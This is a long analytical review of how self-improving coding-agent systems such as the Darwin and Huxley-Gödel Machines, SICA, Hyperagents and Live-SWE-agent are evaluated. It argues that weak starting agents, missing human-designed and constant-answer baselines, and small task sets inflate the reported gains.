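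A loop that starts from a strong agent can also show gains when nothing has improved. Hu and Tang restarted their loops from an instruction that already worked well and used 16 tasks for selection. The measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-classification benchmarks, but accuracy on held-out tasks fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

### The bare model as a baseline

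On LiveCodeBench, the agent with the best SWE-bench score beat the starting agent by 2 points, or one problem. A competition problem includes all the information needed to solve it, so a scaffold can help less than it can in a large software project.

Robeyns and colleagues then ran the loop on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both depend even less on a scaffold. The agents added a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and ways of checking answers, but scores barely improved.

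For questions that fit into a single prompt, the obvious baseline is the model with no scaffold. The plot of this run compares SICA's agents only with one another, but the text of the paper gives o3-mini's own scores. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. If the benchmarks count equally, that is an average of 83%, 7 points above the full agent system's 76%. A rise from 76% to 80% would have looked like successful self-improvement, even though the system would still have done worse than the model it was calling.

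Robeyns and colleagues offer two explanations. In many runs, the main agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent, so the rest of the system had little effect. They also suspect that crude components meant to encourage reasoning interrupted the chain of thought of a model already trained to reason. Passing questions on can explain why the scores barely rose, but by itself it should give about the same score as o3-mini. Something else must explain the shortfall, such as interrupted reasoning, errors in passing on questions and answers, or the time limit. Running o3-mini alone on the same questions under the same time limit would help distinguish these causes.

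A scaffold can also lower a model's score on coding tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which models had to write a missing method in Django. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for use in SWE-agent scored 66.57 without a scaffold and 39.62 inside SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the same scaffold improved from 5.85 without it to 24.51 with it. The larger model seems to have scored lower inside SWE-agent mainly because it ran out of steps, since its score there rose to 63.51 when the limit was 75.

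## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the claim of human-level agent design

Robeyns and colleagues ran no outside agent on SWE-bench. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) later ran SWE-agent, which people had designed, to compare it with their evolved agent, and claimed a "human-level" result. They meant that their agent is as good as the ones people design, not that it programs as well as a person.

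### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both prefer to modify agents that score well. Wang and colleagues argue that a high scorer can be a dead end, while a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Their system therefore rates each agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

rating = tasks the clade passed / tasks the clade attempted

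Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 24 of 40. A's own score is higher, but its clade's rating is 16/50, or 32%, while B's is 28/50, or 56%. The system would usually modify B next, though the choice is partly random so that agents with few results still get a chance.

The system also uses its test budget differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a batch of tasks straight away, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one agent on one task at a time and can drop an agent that keeps failing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only while the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of task attempts so far. This limit allows about 55 agents in 800 attempts.

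The "Gödel" in the name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, perfect knowledge of how good an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) will become is enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this, so the method's value has to be tested by experiment.

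One test measured how well the estimate predicts the best score among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, its correlation with that score was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for SICA's criterion and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Agents with more test results count for more in these figures. With equal weights, the correlations are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so the estimate's advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot, the advantage is large with either weighting.

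### Three methods from one starting agent

To compare their method with its rivals, Wang and colleagues started all three searches from the same agent. They took this agent, which had a Bash tool and a file-editing tool, from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and made minor changes. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. Each method had a budget of 800 task attempts.

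| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Tasks solved, of 60 | Polyglot (%) | Tasks solved, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting agent | 40.0 | 24 | 20.3 | 12 |
| SICA | 50.0 | 30 | 25.4 | 15 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 32 | 27.1 | 16 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 34 | 30.5 | 18 |

(The paper gives only percentages for Polyglot, but all four fit a set of 59 tasks.)

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on each benchmark. If two equally good agents had different results on only two of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, one would lead by two tasks half the time. If they differed on more tasks, a lead that large would be even weaker evidence. The four-task lead over SICA would arise by chance one time in eight if the agents differed on only four tasks, and more often if they differed on more. The 10-task gain over the starting agent is stronger evidence, but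 the search used the same 60 tasks, so some of the gain may be luck or overfitting.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) later repeated the main comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They ran each method three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents solved 52 tasks on average and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's solved 53. Several of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's creators also worked on this paper, so careless handling of their method is unlikely to explain the small difference.

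The savings in time look more dependable. In the original SWE-bench experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, they took 15.7 and 43.2 hours respectively. Reaching about the same score in less than half the time is a real advance in speed, but not in the quality of the agents designed.

As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, giving every method the same starting agent prevents any of them from gaining an advantage by starting lower or higher. But that agent may suit some methods better than others. SICA stopped making progress on SWE-bench after 360 of its 800 attempts because its prompts kept exceeding the model's input limit. Its method lets the agent consult the whole history of the search, which produces long inputs that the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent handled badly. SICA's own starting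 agent might not have got stuck there, so SICA's 50.0% is a poor measure of its method.

The three methods might also rank differently if they started from a stronger agent. Wang and colleagues later used a better starting agent, but they ran only their own method from it.

### From 53.2% to 61.4%

For this larger run, they used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 task attempts. They removed the starting agent's file-editing tool, leaving only Bash, to build fewer assumptions into the agent. They also raised its time limit from one hour to five, for both solving tasks and modifying agents, so that the search wouldn't discard good agents for being slow.

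The new starting agent scored 53.2% on all 500 tasks, while the old one scored 40% on the 60 tasks. This fits the suspicion that the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit tool was doing harm, since an agent without it did better. The longer time limit could also explain the difference, and so could the change of tasks, because the paper doesn't give both agents' scores on the same set. The 95% Wilson interval for 24 out of 60 runs from 29% to 53%, so luck in the 60-task score would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. If most of the 13 points are real, deleting a tool and allowing more time raised the agent's score nearly as much as the whole 800-attempt search had.

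The search then raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, or from 266 tasks to 307. This gain of 8.2 points is about half the 16.7-point gain in the smaller experiment. The stronger starting agent may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues note that a higher baseline makes further improvement harder.

The new starting agent left less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the smaller gain, because the gain also shrank as a share of the tasks left to solve. The old starting agent failed 36 tasks, and the search recovered 10 of them, or 28%. The new one failed 234, and the search recovered 41, or 18%. The difference in budget should have favored the larger run, which had slightly more attempts per task (16 against 13) and a rule for creating agents that allowed about 220 of them, compared with 55 in the smaller run.

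Overfitting and lucky selection probably inflated the first gain more, because a search can fit 60 tasks more easily than 500. The first gain is also so imprecise that the two gains may not differ at all. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about that of a single score, so the 16.7-point gain has a standard error of over 6 points and the 8.2-point gain has one of about 2. The 8.5-point difference between them then has a standard error of about 7. I suspect the better starting agent explains part of the fall, but only running the search from both starting agents, on the same tasks with the same budget, could establish that.

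Wang and colleagues report that the larger run's final agent also beat the best hand-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The paper doesn't name that agent or give its score, which we would need to split the 8.2 points.

### One task ahead of SWE-agent

The comparison with SWE-agent does provide the missing number, and on tasks that the search hadn't used. It used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks. Because 93 of these are also in SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues reported scores both for all 300 and for the 207 new ones. Subtracting the number of new tasks solved from the total solved gives the number solved among the 93 shared tasks.

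| Agent | Model | 207 unseen tasks | 93 shared tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | GPT-5 mini | 72 (34.8%) | 60 | 132 (44.0%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 82 (39.6%) | 61 | 143 (47.6%) |
| Final agent | GPT-5 mini | 83 (40.1%) | 64 | 147 (49.0%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 100 (48.3%) | 70 | 170 (56.7%) |
| Final agent | GPT-5 | 99 (47.8%) | 72 | 171 (57.0%) |

The three GPT-5 mini rows are the best evidence in the paper about human design, since they hold the model constant and include a reference agent. On the unseen tasks, the rise splits like this:

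83 − 72 = (82 − 72) + (83 − 82) = 10 + 1

Solving 11 additional tasks takes the agent from ten tasks behind SWE-agent to one ahead. On all 300 tasks it leads by four, but three of those four come from the 93 tasks that were also used in the search.

Even the 11-task gain over the starting agent is only suggestive, because it amounts to 5.3 points with a standard error of roughly 3.4. Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that the search improved general coding ability and didn't merely fit SWE-bench Verified. The direction of the change supports them, and a gain of 5.3 points on new tasks after 8.2 on the old ones would be respectable if confirmed.

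The two agents were far from equally tuned for GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues produced their own agent through 8,000 attempts with that model. For SWE-agent, they took the version submitted to the leaderboard with Claude 4 Sonnet and replaced the model, keeping the configuration. This was a reasonable way to fill a gap, because the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard had no checked entry for GPT-5 mini. But equal tuning would include adjusting SWE-agent's prompts and limits for the new model, and solving just one more task would erase the other agent's lead.

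The two rows with larger models are harder to interpret because they use different models. SWE-agent's 56.7% is its leaderboard result with Claude 4 Sonnet, while the evolved agent ran on GPT-5. The paper identifies SWE-agent's model in the text but not in the results table. The near-tie doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, since a stronger model could make up for a worse scaffold. Running SWE-agent with GPT-5 would have compared the scaffolds directly.

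### What "human-level" rests on

The abstract bases the claim on the GPT-5 result, a comparison of 171 tasks against 170 in which the two agents used different models. It describes the agent as "matching the best officially checked results of human-engineered coding agents", and Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) kept the claim and this wording in the version published at ICLR.

A checked entry on SWE-bench's leaderboards is one whose results the benchmark's team has reproduced. OpenHands, the reference agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, was also a checked entry. Requiring a reference agent to be checked makes sense, because researchers shouldn't have to match a leaderboard score that nobody else can obtain.

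The best checked entry isn't necessarily the best agent that people have built. The condition excludes agents whose developers never submitted them for checking, and any unchecked entries with higher scores. The choice of benchmark narrows the field further, because SWE-bench describes Lite as a subset for less costly evaluation, and a team that cares about its ranking may enter only SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues used the top checked entry as of 24 October 2025, and such entries are quickly outdated. Matching that entry therefore means reaching only a lower bound on the best human design.

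The claim of "matching" is also hard to support, because a one-task lead on 207 tasks is compatible with the evolved agent being anywhere from about 6 percentage points worse than SWE-agent to 7 points better. The GPT-5 mini comparison does support the claim that a search starting 10 tasks behind SWE-agent closed the gap, give or take several points, without a person writing the changes. I think that's impressive, but it only shows the search catching up with one hand-designed agent, which nobody had tuned for the model it ran on.

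### The methods of 2026

Three papers from the second half of 2026 show what later researchers compared their methods with. The first, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds new ways of making modifications. The system can study two of an agent's attempts at different tasks side by side, or compare the agent's attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line of descent. These comparisons are meant to distinguish failures that may be accidents from repeated ones, which point to a fault in the scaffold.

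Ren and colleagues' method, ELITE, never runs candidate agents on benchmark tasks during the search. In each round, the current agent writes seven separate modifications of itself, inspects the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks establish only that the new agent works as a program.

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divided a scaffold into five modules, including tool use and conversation history management, improved each one separately and then merged them. The search started from Terminus-2, a hand-designed agent, and ran on newly built tasks so that it did not use the benchmarks.

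| Method | Starting agent | Benchmark and model | Start (%) | Rival methods (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | same for both methods | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3 | Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3 | 78.3 |
| ELITE | Darwin Gödel Machine's | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0 | Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7, Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3 | 85.6 |
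| ELITE | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7 | none | 83.3 |
| ModularRSI | Terminus-2 | TerminalBench 2.0, 89 command-line tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 47.6 | Meta-Harness 49.4, AHE 49.8 | 52.4 |
| ModularRSI | Terminus-2 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 73.4 | none | 76.4 |

Liu and colleagues beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Their lead on Polyglot is much clearer, at 93.2% against 77.9%, from a starting score of 50.8%. For an outside comparison, they used other models' leaderboard scores and pointed out that their small model now beat GPT-5. This shows that a good scaffold can make up for a smaller model, but it doesn't show how their scaffold compares with others, because the models differ too.

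Ren and colleagues tested the seven modifications from the first successful round of an ELITE run that began with the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent. One broke the agent, and each of the other six raised its score from 60% to between 76.7% and 83.3%. The whole run ended at 86.7%, so each of those six edits alone produced most of the improvement, as one would expect if the starting agent had a serious fault that was easy to find.

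By contrast, the run from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal but competent hand-designed agent, gained only one task from its first accepted update, rising from 71.7% to 73.3%. The sixth update brought the score to 83.3%. That run used a different model and nobody repeated it, so the comparison isn't controlled. But its 11.7-point gain is more meaningful than its size suggests, because the starting agent was already a reasonable reference and none of the gain came from catching up to that level. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot, without further search.

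Those transfer tests matter because gains on the search tasks didn't always carry over. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines gained 27 and 28 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided them, but their scores on the other two benchmarks changed by between −1.3 and +1.3 points. Some gains did carry over with Qwen-3.7-Plus, where both machines gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 on Polyglot.

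ModularRSI's gains are smaller still, at 4.9 and 3.0 points. Wu and colleagues also tried two less restricted searches, with the same budget, that could change the whole scaffold at once. On TerminalBench, the resulting agents scored 46.4% and 44.2%, slightly below the starting agent. With 89 tasks, these differences are within the noise, but there's no sign of the 10- or 20-point gains that come easily with a weaker starting agent.

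### Comparing across the papers

Liu, Ren, Wu and their colleagues all published SWE-bench Verified scores using versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These scores can be roughly compared, though none of the researchers did so.

| Agent | Reported by | Tasks | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | Liu and colleagues | 60 | 50.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Liu and colleagues | 60 | 60.0 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Liu and colleagues | 60 | 66.7 |
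| Starting agent | Ren and colleagues | 50 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Ren and colleagues | 50 | 63.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Ren and colleagues | 50 | 65.3 |
| ELITE | Ren and colleagues | 50 | 73.3 |
| Terminus-2, unmodified | Wu and colleagues | 500 | 73.4 |
| ModularRSI | Wu and colleagues | 500 | 76.4 |

Before any self-improvement, Terminus-2 scored as well as ELITE's final agent and better than the other agents evolved from weaker starts. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, Wu and colleagues used a preview version of the model, and a score on 50 or 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. Liu and colleagues also evolved their agents with a Qwen model and then switched to DeepSeek, while Ren and colleagues evolved theirs on SWE-bench Pro. Still, someone reading only the Mendel Gödel Machine paper would see a rise from 50.0% to 66.7% with this model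 and could not tell that a hand-designed agent could probably do at least as well.

These four papers suggest that researchers mostly evaluate a new search method against earlier search methods run from the same starting agent. Hand-designed agents appear less often, and in 2026 they appear mostly as starting points. This is useful because a strong starting agent also serves as a baseline for the run. Four papers are too few to characterise a whole field, though.

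In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 87% compare the result with some baseline, 37% give the baseline a matching budget, 60% test on tasks that were not used for selection, and 22% evaluate at least two complete reruns. An AI assistant did much of the coding of the studies, and human coders who checked a random sample found lower rates for unused tasks (45%) and reruns (14%). The survey bears only indirectly on claims of human-level agent design, because a study could pass all of these checks without running any human-designed agent.

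Such an agent requires too little extra testing to justify leaving it out. Testing one on the 60 tasks of a typical search takes 60 attempts, compared with 800 for the search itself.

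## Hyperagents: starting agents that score zero

The starting agents in the coding experiments were weak, but they could all fix some bugs. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine's method beyond coding to judging research papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics. The starting agent scored zero on two of these three tasks, so the entire final score on those tasks counts as improvement.

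### One program with two parts

Getting better at reviewing papers doesn't make an agent better at changing its own code, whereas getting better at coding does. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the agent into a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which modifies the agent's code. Both are part of one editable Python program, the hyperagent, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. The system still uses an archive of earlier agents and chooses parents semi-randomly. The meta agent is not allowed to change the model, the task data, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents.

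The starting task agent makes a single model call. The starting meta agent has a Bash tool and an edit tool that supports string replacement, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent lacked. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. Zhang and colleagues kept both agents simple to leave the search as open as possible.

### Why the first reviewer scored 0.0

In the paper-review task, the agent reads a paper submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, and predicts whether the conference accepted it. The papers come from the dataset of *APRES* (2026), which leaves out author information, so the agent can't simply rely on famous authors' names. An answer counts only if it is the word "accept" or "reject", according to *paper review*, a documentation page for the released code.

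Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.0 to a failure to produce the required format, since the starting agent has no parsing or post-processing for this task. The prompt they print suggests a more basic problem, because the model is never asked for a decision. It is told that it is an agent, given the label `paper_review` and the text of the paper, and asked for a "response", so it could write an excellent review and still score zero.

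The edits that produced the best reviewer show how the search got past this. The first added general advice about reasoning and some error handling. The second added an instruction to accept or reject the paper and to answer with exactly one of those two words. Only later edits dealt with reviewing itself, adding warning signs, checklists and a two-stage procedure of listing weaknesses before deciding.

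A person could have written the key sentence of the second edit in a minute. The starting score of 0.0 therefore gives almost no information about how well GPT-4o, the model used for this task, can judge papers.

### What a constant answer scores

A better baseline than zero is a program that gives every test paper the same answer. Its score is the share of test papers with that label. The dataset appendix says that the researchers sampled papers at random, but it doesn't give the share that were accepted. According to the documentation, each set of 100 has 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so this program scores 0.500.

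The evolved agents' notes on their own results are consistent with this. One agent correctly identified 38% of the accepted papers and 88% of the rejected ones, and was right 63% of the time overall, which implies that the two groups are the same size. Another agent accepted 99% of papers and scored 49%.

What a score means depends heavily on the mix of accepted and rejected papers in the test set. ICLR accepted 30.5% of its submissions in 2024, according to *The AI Review Lottery* (2024). On a test set with that mix, always answering "reject" would score about 0.70, almost the same as the 0.710 that the evolved reviewers reached. On the balanced set they were tested on, 0.710 means 21 more correct decisions than a constant answer would get, which shows a real ability to predict the outcome.

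The hand-designed comparison is the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers. It also makes a single model call, with a long review form in the prompt, and it scored 0.630. The final score then breaks down like this:

0.710 = 0.500 + 0.130 + 0.080

A program could achieve the first term by giving every paper the same answer without reading it. The second term raises the agent to the level of the hand-designed reviewer, and the third is the gain beyond that reviewer. So a constant answer would account for about 70% of the headline rise.

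The search may not have gone through a stage at 0.500, because GPT-4o may have scored 0.55 or 0.60 as soon as the prompt asked for a decision. The missing baseline is the starting agent with one added sentence that states the question and the two permitted answers. Testing it would take 100 model calls and would show how much of the improvement came from better reviewing and how much came from using the right answer format.

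The gain of 0.080 over the hand-designed reviewer is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times and report the median, here with a 95% interval from 0.590 to 0.750. With only five runs, a bootstrap interval for the median (one made by resampling the runs) extends from the worst run to the best. At least one run therefore ended with a reviewer worse than the hand-designed one. The test set is also small, and a score of 0.710 on 100 papers has a standard error of about 0.045. Zhang and colleagues accordingly claim only that several of their top agents beat the existing reviewer.

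The two reviewers also did not get equal tuning. The search had 100 training papers and 100 validation papers, with the same even split as the test set. Hyperagents used the AI-Scientist-v2 reviewer unchanged, with an instruction to reject when unsure. That reviewer's code also contains a more lenient version of the instruction, and it rates every paper from 1 to 10, so Hyperagents could have used the validation papers to choose the instruction and the cut-off for acceptance. This might not have helped much, since the best evolved reviewer also leans towards rejection in doubtful cases.

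### Robot rewards

In the second task, the agent writes a reward function, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward for getting the robot's torso as high as possible. Testing on a different held-out task like this is more demanding than testing on new examples of the same task.

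The starting agent scored 0.060, mostly because its code either referred to variables that the simulator doesn't have or trained the robot to do nothing useful. The evolved agents reached a median of 0.372 (interval 0.355 to 0.436). One of the most valuable edits added a list of the variables that do exist, so part of this gain also came from learning the interface.

The reference is the default reward function, which just pays the robot for height and scores 0.348:

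0.372 − 0.060 = (0.348 − 0.060) + (0.372 − 0.348) = 0.288 + 0.024

Over nine tenths of the rise only brings the agents up to the level of the default reward, which takes a few lines to write. The remaining 0.024 is small, but even the worst of the five runs beat the default. This gain reflects a change in the robot's behaviour. The default reward makes the robot stand as tall as it can, while the evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump.

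Zhang and colleagues chose this test because training on the obvious reward gets stuck at standing, so the default is more a trivial baseline than an expert one. A proper reference agent would produce the kind of reward written by an engineer who knows that jumping works better, and that reward might score well above 0.372.

### A rival before and after adaptation

The comparison with the older method shows how much a little adaptation can improve a baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran both the original Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-custom, a version they had adapted by hand, on the new tasks.

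| Method | Paper review: median (interval) | Robot rewards: median (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unadapted | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-custom | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
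| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The adaptation rewrote the prompt used to propose each change. The original prompt covers only coding, while the rewritten one includes the task agent's code, a task description and a report of the results. With that change, the median score on paper review rose from 0.0 to 0.590, and the new method's lead shrank from 0.710 to 0.120.

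Both versions are legitimate baselines, but for different claims. The unadapted version supports the claim that a person has to fit the older method to each new kind of task, while a hyperagent can do this fitting itself. People still have to supply each task's data loading and scoring, as *HyperAgents*, an outside review of the released code, points out. Testing whether a self-modifying meta agent searches better than a fixed procedure requires DGM-custom, because otherwise the fixed procedure loses because it wasn't told what the task is.

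The results leave that second question open. The hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant, and five runs per method provide only weak evidence either way. If the significance test compared the runs in pairs, it could give p < 0.05 only if it was one-sided and the hyperagents won all five pairs, so a single loss could cause it to miss a real advantage.

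The ablations have the same problem with the answer format. On paper review, both reduced versions have a median of 0.0, so at least three of each version's five runs never learned to give a valid answer. These scores show a difference in finding the format, but they are weak evidence of which version would design better reviewers once it had the format. The unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine's best run scored 0.510, about what a constant answer would score.

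The format problem could also have held back the robotics scores, because the search optimised both tasks together. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right didn't go on to the full training set for either task, and the system counted the remaining tasks as zero. A modification that improved robot rewards but left the reviews unreadable would have added little to an agent's score.

The version in which the original meta agent makes every edit rose from 0.060 to 0.213 on robotics, about half of the full method's gain. *Hyperagents* describes this version as showing little to no improvement, and a summary of the work in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the improvement from both ablations near zero on both tasks. Both descriptions understate this version's gain on robotics.

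### The imp@k measure

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to measure how good a meta agent is at improving other agents. For this they define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent, which stays fixed, generates up to k new task agents from a starting one, and

imp@k = score of the best generated agent − score of the starting agent

Hyperagents chooses the best agent by its validation score and calculates the gain on held-out test tasks, which keeps much of the luck in choosing that agent from inflating the gain.

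Hyperagents also reports results on a task that the earlier runs hadn't used, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent sees a problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a student's attempt, and must assign one of four grades. The starting agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format. After 50 iterations with the original meta agent, the median was still 0.0 (interval 0.0 to 0.130). With meta agents taken from the paper review and robotics runs, imp@50 was 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630).

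A further experiment makes this result more convincing. Transferring only the evolved meta agent, and starting from the original task agent, gave an imp@50 of 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. So the improvement that carried over to a different kind of task was in the meta agent, which makes the modifications.

The advantage that carried over may simply be access to earlier test results, though. The original meta agent's program receives the location of those results but, according to the review of the code, never passes it on to the model. The evolved meta agents had added code to read and summarise the results. A meta agent that can see every answer was marked wrong has a good chance of finding the format problem, while one that is told only to "modify any part of the codebase" may change the wrong things for 50 rounds. Adding the location of the results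 to the original instruction would test how much of the 0.630 comes from access to them.

The size of imp@k also depends on the starting task agent. A final grader that scores 0.630 has an imp@50 of 0.630 when measured from the actual starting agent, which scored zero. Its imp@50 would be around 0.3 or 0.4 if the starting agent always gave the same answer, depending on the mix of grades. It would be −0.040 if the starting agent were ProofAutoGrader, a hand-designed grader that scored 0.670 on the same test.

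Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that imp@k counts a gain from 0.0 to 0.1 the same as one from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second is usually harder, and they use it mainly to compare methods from matched starting points. That use is sound and supports the conclusion that the evolved meta agents are better than the original one. But the 0.630 score is not a general measure of a meta agent's skill, and it isn't comparable with an imp@50 from a different starting point.

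Hyperagents also tests a starting agent that is harder to improve. With ProofAutoGrader as the task agent and a transferred meta agent, 200 iterations raised the score from 0.670 to 0.700 on the 100 test tasks. That difference is within the noise, so the paper also compares both graders on the full benchmark, where accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Some of those tasks had guided the search, which may slightly inflate the new grader's score. The average distance from the experts' marks hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The four-point gain from a competent start is much smaller than the 63-point gain from zero, but none of it comes from learning how to give a valid answer.

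## Live-SWE-agent: starting from a short agent that already scores well

Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from November 2025, always started from a competent agent, whereas Hyperagents did so only in one extra run, on grading mathematics. Live-SWE-agent builds on mini-SWE-agent, a human-written agent that already solved between 60% and 74% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model.

### A strong agent in about 100 lines

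The core of mini-SWE-agent is a loop that sends the model the issue and the conversation so far, extracts one shell command from the text of the reply, runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The loop repeats until the model submits its fix or reaches a limit, by default 250 steps or $3. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), the loop is 100 lines long and doesn't need function calling, the special format in which many models request tools.

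The prompt contains more human design than the loop does. Its recommended steps are to find the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix the code, rerun the script and test edge cases. It also shows the model how to create a file and print numbered lines from the command line.

SWE-bench's maintainers compare models in mini-SWE-agent. They were mainly interested in evaluating language models when they created the benchmark, but the top entries had become elaborate systems, some of which make several attempts and review them. Other benchmarks have also adopted mini-SWE-agent. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing of coding agents, the DeepSWE benchmark runs every model in it, and DeepSWE's creators acknowledge that this makes the test less like the products people use.

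The short agent that Live-SWE-agent starts from was meant as a measuring tool, but it also competes well with other agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, cites its score of over 74% and concludes that most of the scaffolding in commercial agents is unnecessary for benchmarks. That scaffolding has other uses, such as preventing damage to users' code, recovering from errors and controlling costs, which don't count toward a SWE-bench score.

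A 100-line agent can score above 20% and is at least as easy to follow as a poor one. This weakens one reason for starting a self-improvement run from the poor one, which is that readers can see what each change added.

### Writing tools during the task

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the text that mini-SWE-agent sends to the model. The new prompt includes instructions for writing tools, which are Python scripts that the model saves and runs like any other command. After every command, the model also receives an instruction to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help. The loop stays the same, and there is no search beforehand.

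One typical tool edits files and prints a warning if it can't find the text to be replaced. The standard command `sed` gives no such warning, so a model can miss a failed edit. Other tools are written for a single issue. For a bug in a library catalogue, the model wrote a script that displays the language fields of MARC files, which store bibliographic records.

Some of this comes from the prompt, which tells the model that it "should at least create a simple edit tool". A better edit tool was one of the main things the Darwin Gödel Machine had to discover, whereas here a person suggested it and the model only had to write it.

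Live-SWE-agent also discards its tools after each task, and Xia and colleagues leave saving them to future work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* counts an agent as self-improving only if its changes last, so Live-SWE-agent does not qualify under that definition. Its results are still useful here because they show how a good starting agent affects the reported gain.

### Gains of three to five points

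On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, the scores were:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Live-SWE-agent (%) | Gain (points) | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 | 16 |

The standard error of each gain is about 2 points, by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Only the gain with Claude 4.5 Sonnet is clearly larger than noise.

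Four gains in the same direction are better evidence than one. But Xia and colleagues reused published baseline results wherever possible instead of rerunning the baselines. If the published mini-SWE-agent runs differed from the paper's own setup, for example in software version or model settings, that could have shifted all four gains in the same direction.

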